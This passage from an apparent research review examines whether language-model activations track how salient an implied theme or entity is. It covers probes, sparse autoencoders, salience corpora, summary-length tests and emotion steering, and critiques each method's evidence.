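| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
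|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic without expressing it | 39% |
| Writes a story without expressing it | 76% |
| Discusses other people without expressing it | 83% |
| Guessing | 7% |

The probe does better than chance even when the character never expresses the emotion, which seems to show a persistent signal. But the researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the constructed dialogues. When they ran it on a large collection of natural documents, its scores were very low everywhere, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion.

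The order of the accuracies fits that suspicion. The probe did best when the character talked about other people, though one might expect a probe that detects the character's emotional state to do best when the character expresses the emotion openly. A language model asked to write for a secretly furious character may make the character talk about angrier people and events, which would reveal the emotion. The held-out dialogues came from the same five situations as the training dialogues, so they would share this pattern. Training on four situations and testing on the fifth would be a harder test.

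The linear probe's failure to find a persistent signal doesn't rule one out, because the model could encode it nonlinearly. The researchers also found a direction for deflected emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. They suggest that the model may keep its representation of an emotion at the point in the text where the emotion first came up, and retrieve it when needed.

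### How attention can bring a theme back

Attention makes such retrieval possible. In each layer, an attention head computes two short vectors from every token's activation, a key and a value. The key helps later tokens to find the token, and the value holds the information they can copy from it. A later token computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with the keys of the tokens before it:

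αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each. The weight αⱼ determines how much of token j's value goes into the later token's activation.

Suppose one token in Mara's first chapter holds information about her envy, and 100 other tokens come before the current one. When the text returns to her sister's house, the query matches that token's key with a score of 6 and all the others with a score of 0, so the token gets a weight of 403/503, or 80%. During the chapter at work, the query matches every key equally, and the token's weight is about 1%.

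The model can attend to the keys and values of earlier tokens for as long as the text fits in its context window, so the tokens in between don't have to represent the emotion. The activations could therefore contain almost no envy during the chapter at work, although the model could still use it later. This would also explain an earlier result, in which the emotion score rose again when a pronoun referred back to a calm friend.

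Blocking attention from the later mention of the house to the first chapter could test this. If the envy score then disappeared, the model must have been retrieving the envy from that chapter. If the score remained, tokens in between must have been carrying the envy, perhaps in a form the probe couldn't detect. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that retrieval may explain persistent emotions, but they don't claim to have demonstrated it.

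### The tokens with the highest scores

If a concept's signal is local, scoring a whole text for that concept requires a way to combine the scores of its tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this, using datasets that mark which part of a text or image expresses a concept. Many tokens in the marked parts scored no higher than unrelated tokens, but a few, which the researchers call SuperActivators, scored far higher. Their detector reports a concept if the highest token score in the text exceeds a threshold.

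They measured success with the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of reported cases that are correct, with recall R, the share of actual cases that the detector reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives results on three text datasets for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open Meta model that handles text and images. PERSUADE consists of argumentative essays, and the GoEmotions column is for an augmented version of the Reddit comments that Barenholtz used.

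| Source of the text's score | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Single vector for the whole text | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Asking the model whether the concept is present | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token beats the best alternative by 9 to 12 points on text. The largest gain in the study was 14 points on COCO, a photo dataset, and the gains on two other image datasets were 6 and 11 points.

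Reading the signal at the last token worked about as well as reading it at a random one. This is a reason to be cautious about measuring it only at the end of a long text, though a probe trained specifically on last tokens, like those of Abdelwahab and colleagues, might do better.

A high maximum could be useful even if most tokens in the marked parts stood out, so Goldberg and colleagues checked how many do by lowering the threshold step by step. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of tokens in the marked parts exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds let in too many unrelated tokens. A detector with the threshold fixed at the top 10% also beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, so the advantage doesn't depend on tuning the threshold for each concept.

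Their explanation is that some attention heads both look for a concept and write more of it into the activations. In a simplified head of this kind, with no other influences, token i's score sᵢ changes from one layer to the next as follows:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

The constants λ and γ set how strongly the head writes the concept and how selectively it attends to it. High-scoring tokens attend more strongly to other high-scoring tokens, so they gain the most. For example, if one of 100 tokens scores 2, one scores 1 and the rest score 0, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the scores after one layer are 2.36, 1.08 and 0.02. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.28, while the gap between the second and the rest grows from 1 to only 1.07.

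Goldberg and colleagues found heads that partly fit this description for every concept and model they studied. Disabling them narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why some tokens start with higher scores than others. If it is right, amplification stretches the top of the scale, so a peak twice as high need not mean twice as much envy.

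### Mean, maximum and last token

The best way to detect a concept may also be a poor way to measure its salience. Suppose that three short letters have these envy scores at eight tokens:

| Letter | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confession near the start | 0, 0, 9, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 9 | 0 |
| Envy throughout | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Envy in the closing words | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 6 | 1.13 | 6 | 6 |

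The second letter ranks highest by mean, the first by maximum, and the third by last token. A threshold of 5 on the maximum would miss the letter that is about envy throughout.

The maximum suits a search for any sign of a concept, which is what Goldberg and colleagues tested. The last token may suit a prediction of what the model will write next. Of the three, the mean comes closest to the share of a text that a theme takes up, but one intense paragraph in a long text hardly changes it. Another measure is the fraction of tokens above a modest threshold, which shows how far the theme extends but not how intense it is. At a threshold of 2.5, this fraction is one in eight for the first and third letters and seven in eight for the second.

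Varying the number of sentences that imply the concept in the Toronto stories could show which rule best measures how salient the concept is. The stories might have 2, 8, 16 or 24 such sentences out of 32, and readers would rate how much the concept matters to each story. A good rule would rank the stories in the same order as the readers do. Placing the sentences early in some stories and late in others would show how much each rule depends on position.

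### Features learned without labels

All these scores start from a concept that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions without labels. It converts an activation x into a list of features f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = S(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices W and D and the constants b and c so that the rebuilt activation x̂ is as close to x as possible. S keeps the largest positive entries and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder may have 16,000 features and use about 20 of them for each token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature, or have a language model do so, and give the feature a name.

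This procedure doesn't favour themes over details, because rebuilding one token's activation requires information about that token, including its spelling, grammar and place in the sentence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemma-2-2B feature that responds to "The" at the start of a sentence. Features that fire on single tokens would make a model seem to represent only details, even if it also represented a theme across a whole page.

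The temporal version reserves 20% of the features for information that changes slowly. Training rewards these features for being similar on neighbouring tokens and different across unrelated texts. Without the second condition, the features could satisfy the first by never changing. The other 80% are free to represent the remaining details.

In Gemma-2-2B, the largest jump in these slow features from one token to the next, relative to the change in the activation, averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 in a standard autoencoder with the same 20/80 split. Reconstruction quality was the same, at 75% of the variance explained. Small probes on the temporal features also identified the subject of exam questions better than probes on the standard features, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech.

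These features were trained to change smoothly, so their smoothness is not in itself a finding about the model. The reconstruction didn't get worse, which is better evidence that the activations contain slowly changing information, though the other 80% of the features could have partly compensated. Exam subjects are also easy to tell apart, since a question on European history uses different words from one on medicine.

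A further experiment joined four unrelated texts: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features mostly switched on and off at the boundaries between texts, but some kept firing in later texts unrelated to them. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains some of the earlier context. If so, activations can carry a topic beyond the passage it belongs to, even though the ambition probes and the emotion directions mostly followed the current sentence. A feature that persists like this would not reliably indicate what the current passage is about.

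How far a feature reaches across a text also depends on training. In one variant, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it. In Pythia-160m, a much smaller model, this raised accuracy by 11 points at identifying which question a token came from and lowered it by 10 points at identifying the token's part of speech.

### Features for whole passages

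In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than on single-token activations. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open Alibaba model. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average it receives, while the Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately. A subject shared by both chunks helps with that prediction, but details such as a particular phrase rarely do.

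In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from Mean-Chunk passed a test for high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level autoencoder. A feature passed if at least six of the ten texts that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. Cross-Chunk features were the most persistent. They fired in two adjacent chunks of one document more often than in two chunks from different documents, by a wider margin than features from any other version.

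Wang and colleagues then tested whether the features could match two chunks from the same document that shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right partner in its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder. One correct match paired two passages about volcanic activity that shared no content words. Exact word matching can't match them, but averaged static word vectors might, because words such as "lava" and "eruption" have similar vectors.

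The experiment most relevant to implied concepts tested backtracking, where someone abandons a plan and tries another. A passage can describe backtracking without the usual cue "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", or contain the cue without backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". The researchers chose one backtracking feature from each autoencoder, fixed its threshold and tested it on passages rewritten without cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of these passages, while those from the standard and temporal autoencoders detected less than 5%. The Mean-Chunk feature also rarely activated on passages with the cues but no backtracking.

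The temporal autoencoder had the best average recall on the original passages across the five kinds of reasoning tested, so it would have looked like the best detector without the rewritten passages, which remove the cues. Its features change slowly from token to token, but the one tested evidently still depended on particular words. The result covers only one feature from each autoencoder, and the rewritten passages may still share vocabulary with the originals, such as words for obstacles and alternatives. A word-based classifier trained on the original passages and tested on the rewritten ones would show how much the shared vocabulary helps detection.

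Chunk features could in principle also reflect how much of a chunk a theme takes up. If envy adds the same amount to every token that expresses it, it contributes six times as much to the average of a chunk where 60% of the tokens express it as to one where 10% do. But the autoencoder keeps only about 128 of its 65,536 features active for each chunk, so a slight theme may drop out. Wang and colleagues tested whether features fire on the right passages and connect related ones, but those tests don't show whether a feature is stronger when its theme takes up more of the chunk.

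## Agreement with human judgement, the model's own answers and steering

If activations track how much a passage is about envy, their scores should rise and fall with another measure of it. That measure has to come from outside the model, such as readers' ratings of each passage. Showing that the model also uses the score requires an intervention, such as steering.

Graded human ratings already exist for some properties. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* used ratings of concreteness, and its probes accurately separated the most concrete from the most abstract in shallow layers. But a passage can be full of concrete words without being about concreteness. The peak and moderate vignettes in *AIPsy-Affect* are closer to a scale of salience, though only their author has judged them. A more developed scale exists for the salience of entities.

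### Counting summaries

Zeldes and Lin use GUM, Georgetown University's corpus of English texts, which range from courtroom transcripts to travel guides. Including an extra test set of unusual genres, such as poetry and medical notes, the corpus has 281 documents and about 268,000 tokens. The scores depend on which entities each of a document's five summaries mentions. In a check on 3,283 entities, annotators agreed almost perfectly on these mentions (a kappa of 0.98).

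That agreement is about whether a summary mentions an entity, not whether the entity is important enough to belong there. Disagreement about importance appears as differences among the summaries, and there are only five. If each summary has a 60% chance of mentioning Mara and a 40% chance of mentioning her sister, Mara scores higher 63% of the time, the two tie 20% of the time, and her sister scores higher 17% of the time. A one-point difference between two entities is therefore weak evidence that one is more important, although a trend over thousands of entities can still be clear.

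The scores also cluster at the two ends of the scale. Over 62% of mentions belong to entities that score 0 and almost 17% to entities that score 5, leaving about a fifth for the four levels in between. A probe that only separated central entities from irrelevant ones would therefore correlate well with the whole scale, so a test of whether a model represents degrees of salience should also examine the entities scoring 1 to 4 on their own.

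People wrote all five summaries for the development and test sets, but language models wrote four of the five for the much larger training set, and people then corrected those four. If a model's activations matched the training-set scores, part of the match could come from similarities between language models rather than agreement with human judgement.

### Frequent mention and importance

The number of times a text mentions an entity is the closest counterpart to the explicit mention of a concept. Zeldes and Lin find that this number correlates with salience, but that no single factor determines salience. For example, a travel guide to Oakland names the novelists Amy Tan and Maya Angelou, but none of the five summaries of the guide mentions either of them, while all five mention Oakland.

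Salience also varies with the kind of entity, and this effect depends on the genre. Across the corpus, people are the most likely to be salient once mentioned, but in travel guides they rank fourth, behind places, plants and animals. Entities introduced early in a document also tend to be more salient (the correlation between position and score is −0.25), while position within a sentence is barely correlated with salience (−0.06).

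A probe that only counted mentions would thus partly match the salience scores. Testing only entities that occur once, which make up over 72% of those in the training set, could rule this out. They all have the same mention count, so a probe that ranked them correctly would have to rely on something else. However, most of them probably score 0, so there would be few salient examples, and the test would still have to control for how early each entity appears.

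### Salient entities and the predictability of a text

Training gives a model a reason to track whatever makes the coming text easier to predict. Lin and Zeldes (2026), in *Expect the Unexpected?*, tested whether salient entities do this. Their measure is surprisal, which is high for words that a model considers unlikely:

surprisal = −log p(word | text before it)

They took an entity from a document, put its name and a colon before each of the document's sentences, and computed each sentence's average surprisal with a small version of GPT-2. In a text about discrimination, for example, they put "Discrimination:" (salience score 5) and "Psychologists:" (salience score 0) before the same sentences.

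Sentences were easier to predict after the name of a salient entity. For entities that scored 5, average surprisal was 0.35 standard deviations below the document's mean, compared with 0.02 above it for entities that scored 0. Surprisal fell almost steadily as the score rose. When Lin and Zeldes also controlled for the length of the name and for names nested inside longer phrases, the figures were 0.47 below and 0.04 above. The effect was strongest in texts that stay on one topic and weakest in conversations.

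This fits the idea that knowing what a text is about helps prediction, but some of the drop may come from repetition. One test sentence, "The prevalence of discrimination across racial groups in contemporary America," contains the word in the prompt, and language models tend to give a higher probability to words that have just appeared. Salient entities usually recur more often, so their names get more of this boost. Word association could also contribute, because "discrimination" and "racial" often occur together. Leaving the entity's own mentions out of the average, and comparing the rest with static word vectors, would show how much of the drop remains.

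It is less clear whether salient entities are themselves surprising. In running text, entities with a salience score of at least 1 had a surprisal about 0.1 standard deviations higher than those with a score of 0, but surprisal didn't rise steadily from 1 to 5. Lin and Zeldes write in their abstract that the difference holds after controls for position, length and nesting. But in their regression with these controls, salience has a coefficient of −0.047 per point, which appears to mean that more salient entities are less surprising. The result doesn't support either direction until this conflict is resolved.

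### Entities are not themes

These findings are about entities rather than themes. Annotators can mark each reference to an entity, but a text may convey a theme such as envy without referring to it. If a summary reads "Mara cannot forgive her sister for the new house", annotators have to infer whether it conveys envy, and they will probably agree less often than they did about entities. The factors that are associated with salience may also differ, since a theme has no grammatical role and may never occur as a noun.

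The work on entities therefore suggests a way to build a scale for themes, but it provides no evidence that activations follow such a scale. Five people could summarise each passage, and other readers could judge how many of the summaries convey envy. More summaries would make the scale finer.

### Environmental, social and governance content

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) comes closer to studying themes. It tested whether activations can measure how much a text concerns environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The study used 2,000 sentences per concept from company reports and news. Three experts had labelled each sentence as containing the concept or not, with agreement (kappa) between 0.87 and 0.93. Keywords helped to select some of the sentences but did not determine their labels, since a word like "green" can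 describe a traffic light.

The researchers probed four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on nearly every layer and combined the layers' scores with logistic regression. The table compares the probes' AUCs with those of methods that use only words, an embedding model that turns each sentence into one vector, and the four models' own yes-or-no answers.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
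|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words from a 16-term list | 0.880 | 0.734 | 0.768 |
| Shares of 25 LDA topics | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.780 |
| Weighted counts of words and word pairs | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.894 |
| Embedding model | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.918 |
| Models' own answers | 0.969–0.980 | 0.860–0.937 | 0.830–0.861 |
| Probes | 0.982–0.985 | 0.972–0.976 | 0.909–0.913 |

The results for the models' own answers come from a 500-sentence test set, and the other results come from cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

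The word list and the topic shares do much worse than the probes, but a classifier trained on word counts comes close. For environmental content, it misranks almost 5 in every 100 pairs of a positive and a negative sentence, while the probes misrank fewer than 2. For governance, the figures are about 11 and 9, and the best probe's accuracy is only 0.8 points higher than the classifier's. The governance labels thus provide little evidence that the probes track more than vocabulary. The environmental and social labels provide more evidence, though averaged static word vectors might perform somewhat better than word counts.

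Almost every sentence also appeared inside a prompt that asked about the concept and usually defined it. The activations may therefore encode the model's answer to that question, which it might never compute when reading ordinary text. For the concept of governance, Hazenoot and colleagues compared seven prompts, one of which was the sentence alone. In three models, last-token probes reached about 83% accuracy on the sentence alone and 86% to 88% with the best prompt. Always answering "no" would be right about 73% of the time. The question helps, but probes can recover much of the information without it.

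### Probes against the models' own answers on ESG

Hazenoot and colleagues also trained the probes on 1,000 sentences and compared them with the models' own answers on the 500-sentence test set. The probes were more accurate in all 12 combinations of model and concept, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information missing from the models' responses.

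Another possible explanation is that the probes learned how these particular experts apply the labels, which a model given only a short definition can't do. For instance, the experts counted a sentence about equal pay and an inclusive culture as governance, but not one about directors' duty to disclose conflicts of interest. They disagreed with about half of Gemma-4-31B-it's "yes" answers to the governance question.

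A different threshold for "yes" would not remove the whole gap, because the models' answers also have lower AUCs, and AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. But the experts' conventions can also affect which sentences should rank higher. With only 100 labelled sentences, the probes matched the models' answers in eight of the 12 combinations. This could mean that the information is easy to read from the activations, or that a few examples are enough to convey the experts' main conventions. Giving the models the same examples in their prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

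### Ten sentences, some of them about the concept

The labels don't indicate how strongly a sentence concerns its concept, so Hazenoot and colleagues built a scale from paragraphs of ten sentences, k of which contained the concept, with k ranging from 0 to 10. For each concept, they made 30 paragraphs at every value of k and tested whether a paragraph's score rose with k.

The score rose with k for every method. For probes on activations averaged over all tokens, Spearman's correlation between score and k was 0.82 to 0.93. It was still 0.76 to 0.91 after excluding paragraphs in which no sentence or every sentence contained the concept, so the trend doesn't depend on those extremes. Concept directions from a Recursive Feature Machine, which learns which combinations of activation values matter most for a classification, gave correlations of 0.41 to 0.83.

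Comparing ways of combining tokens supports the earlier point that the best method for detecting a concept may be a poor measure of its share of a text. Taking the highest value of each activation entry across the tokens often gave the best accuracy on single sentences, but it usually correlated less strongly with k than averaging did. For governance in Qwen-3-8B, the correlation with k was 0.61 using the highest values and 0.82 using the average.

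A high correlation with k does not require any sense of how strongly each sentence develops the concept. Suppose that the average token of a concept sentence scores 3, the average token of any other sentence scores −3, and all ten sentences have the same length. The paragraph's score is then:

(3k − 3(10 − k)) / 10 = 0.6k − 3

The score rises by 0.6 with each added concept sentence, and the detector treats all concept sentences alike. The test therefore measures how much of a paragraph contains the concept. A paragraph with three passing references to recycling could score as high as one with three sentences about a poisoned river.

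Word counts should also rise with k, because each added sentence contains more words related to the concept. Hazenoot and colleagues did not include a word-based method in this test, so the test can't distinguish a growing share of the concept from a growing share of its words. They leave a comparison with human ratings of degree to future work. Such ratings would be most useful for paragraphs with the same k, where only the strength of the individual sentences differs.

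### What survives in a shorter summary

Another measure of how salient a piece of information is, is how short a summary can get before leaving it out. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked 13 language models to summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, expecting the least important information to disappear first.

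They needed a way to follow a piece of information from one length to the next. For each kind of document, a language model proposed questions that summaries usually answer, such as which condition a clinical trial treats. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A third checked which claims a summary supported. The score for a question is:

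answerability = claims that the summary supports / all claims in the full answer

If the full answer contains four claims and a ten-word summary supports one of them, the score is 0.25. A question whose score stays high in short summaries counts as salient.

The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. For the trials, even ten-word summaries tended to include the focus of the study and the condition. Details of the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. This order did not depend only on how common each topic was. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts regularly kept some of that information.

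Trienes and colleagues compared which claims two sets of summaries included, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The models were quite consistent across repeated summaries, with an alpha of about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other documents. Models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini.

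Eighteen experts rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated only weakly with what the models kept in their summaries. The models' own ratings did not match their summaries either, so asking a model what is important doesn't reveal what it will keep.

However, the experts and the models did different tasks. The experts rated a type of question for a whole kind of document, after seeing one example answer, while the models summarised particular documents. An expert may consider adverse effects vital and still leave them out of a ten-word summary. Some information also takes fewer words to state, and a condition is quicker to name than a study design. Having experts write summaries at the same five lengths would show more directly whether people and models set different priorities.

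The study shows that models treat importance as a matter of degree when they summarise, but it measures only their output, not their activations, and its topics are pieces of information rather than themes such as envy. Something in the activations presumably supports these choices, but it could take many forms. For example, the model might choose afresh at each word of the summary. One could test for an earlier signal by probing the activations while the model reads the document, to predict the shortest summary in which each topic will appear.

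### Spoken emphasis in activations and in answers

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines a model's activations and answers more closely. It studies whether models can predict from a written sentence which words a reader will stress aloud. Emphasis on a word is different from the salience of a concept, so the study is useful here mainly for its method.

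Software labelled each word in recorded audiobooks with one of three levels of prominence, based on its combined pitch, loudness and duration. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained linear probes on Qwen3.8 27B and also asked the model to label the words, with up to 500 example sentences in the prompt. Accuracy on the three levels is only part of the result, because function words such as "the" are rarely stressed, so looking words up in a list can also give good accuracy.

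For this reason, they also compared occurrences of the same word, using 948 words that readers stressed in some places and not in others. For each word, they computed how well a method's scores separated the stressed occurrences from the rest. A method that uses only the word and ignores its context gives every occurrence the same score and gets an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy, three levels | AUC within the same word |
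|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 62.0% | 0.50 |
| Probe on the starting vectors | 62.9% | 0.52 |
| Model's answer, no examples | 58.6% | 0.53 |
| Model's answer, 500 examples | 62.0% | 0.63 |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% | 0.69 |

The model's answers are no more accurate than the word list. However, the comparison within words shows that the answers contain information about context, though less than the probe finds. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis estimate that the answers cover about 63% of the distance between the starting vectors and the best layer.

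Several attempts to close the gap had little or no effect. Adjusting the model's answer probabilities on separate data raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Asking the model which words would be read longest and loudest did not help, nor did asking it to compare words in pairs. Commercial models relied heavily on the rule of thumb that the last word gets the highest level. GPT-4o gave the last word that level in 81% of sentences, compared with 32% in the recordings.

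Like the ESG probes, this probe had many more labelled sentences than the model saw in its prompt. But here the same probe, with the same training data, gained little from the starting vectors, so anything it found beyond word identity must have come from the later layers. This doesn't show that the model has a notion of emphasis that it fails to report, because the probe may combine features, such as grammar and word position, that the model never combines when it answers. The labels also record one person's reading of each sentence, and two people reading the same text agreed on only 64% of the words.

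Comparing occurrences of the same word would also work for envy. Researchers could collect passages that each use the word "envy" once, have readers rate how much the envy matters, and measure whether a probe ranks the passages as the readers do. A probe that detects only the word would score 0.5, as it does for emphasis. The model's own ratings would be worth recording but shouldn't replace the readers' ratings, because models' answers about emphasis didn't match their activations, and their answers about importance didn't match their summaries.

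### Steering Claude's preferences

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion directions, they expressed its preferences among activities as Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing activity A over activity B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities start with equal ratings, a gain of 212 points raises the chance of choosing the steered one from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering correlated at 0.85 with the effects the researchers had predicted from the activations.

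These effects show that the directions influence Claude's choices, although Hong's steering in Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed. They don't show that differences in strength between ordinary passages reflect how salient an emotion is. Two relationships are involved:

s = f(salience, other features of the text)

y = g(s, other activations)

Here s is the emotion score and y is the model's choice. Steering changes s directly and shows that y depends on it, which is a finding about g. It doesn't test whether s rises with salience, because it bypasses f. Similarly, holding a match to a thermostat may switch off the heating, which shows that the heating depends on the thermostat but not that the thermostat measures the room's temperature correctly.

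The correlation of 0.85 does not fill this gap, because it was computed across different emotions rather than different amounts of one. If pleasant emotions raised an activity's rating and unpleasant ones lowered it through a single shared component, the correlation would be high even if the "blissful" score were the same for mild contentment and overwhelming joy. Varying the steering strength would not settle the matter either. If doubling the strength of "blissful" steering doubled its effect, the model's choices would be sensitive to the size of s, but the size of s in an ordinary passage could still depend on vocabulary or certainty.

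The AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting steered the models better than any other method. A method's success at steering is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects concepts in text.

An experiment on envy could connect the two relationships by using only differences in strength that occur naturally. Researchers would first have readers rate passages and confirm that the envy score s rises with the ratings. They would then take a passage with faint envy and move its activation h along the envy direction v until its score matched that of a passage with strong envy:

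h′ = h + (s_strong − s_faint) v / ‖v‖

The model would then summarise the altered passage in ten words. Suppose its summaries mentioned Mara's envy more often than before, and equally large changes in random directions had no such effect. This would show that a difference in score as large as those between real passages is enough to change what the model treats as important. The summaries would also need to stay accurate in other respects, because a model that inserted envy into every summary would produce the same increase.
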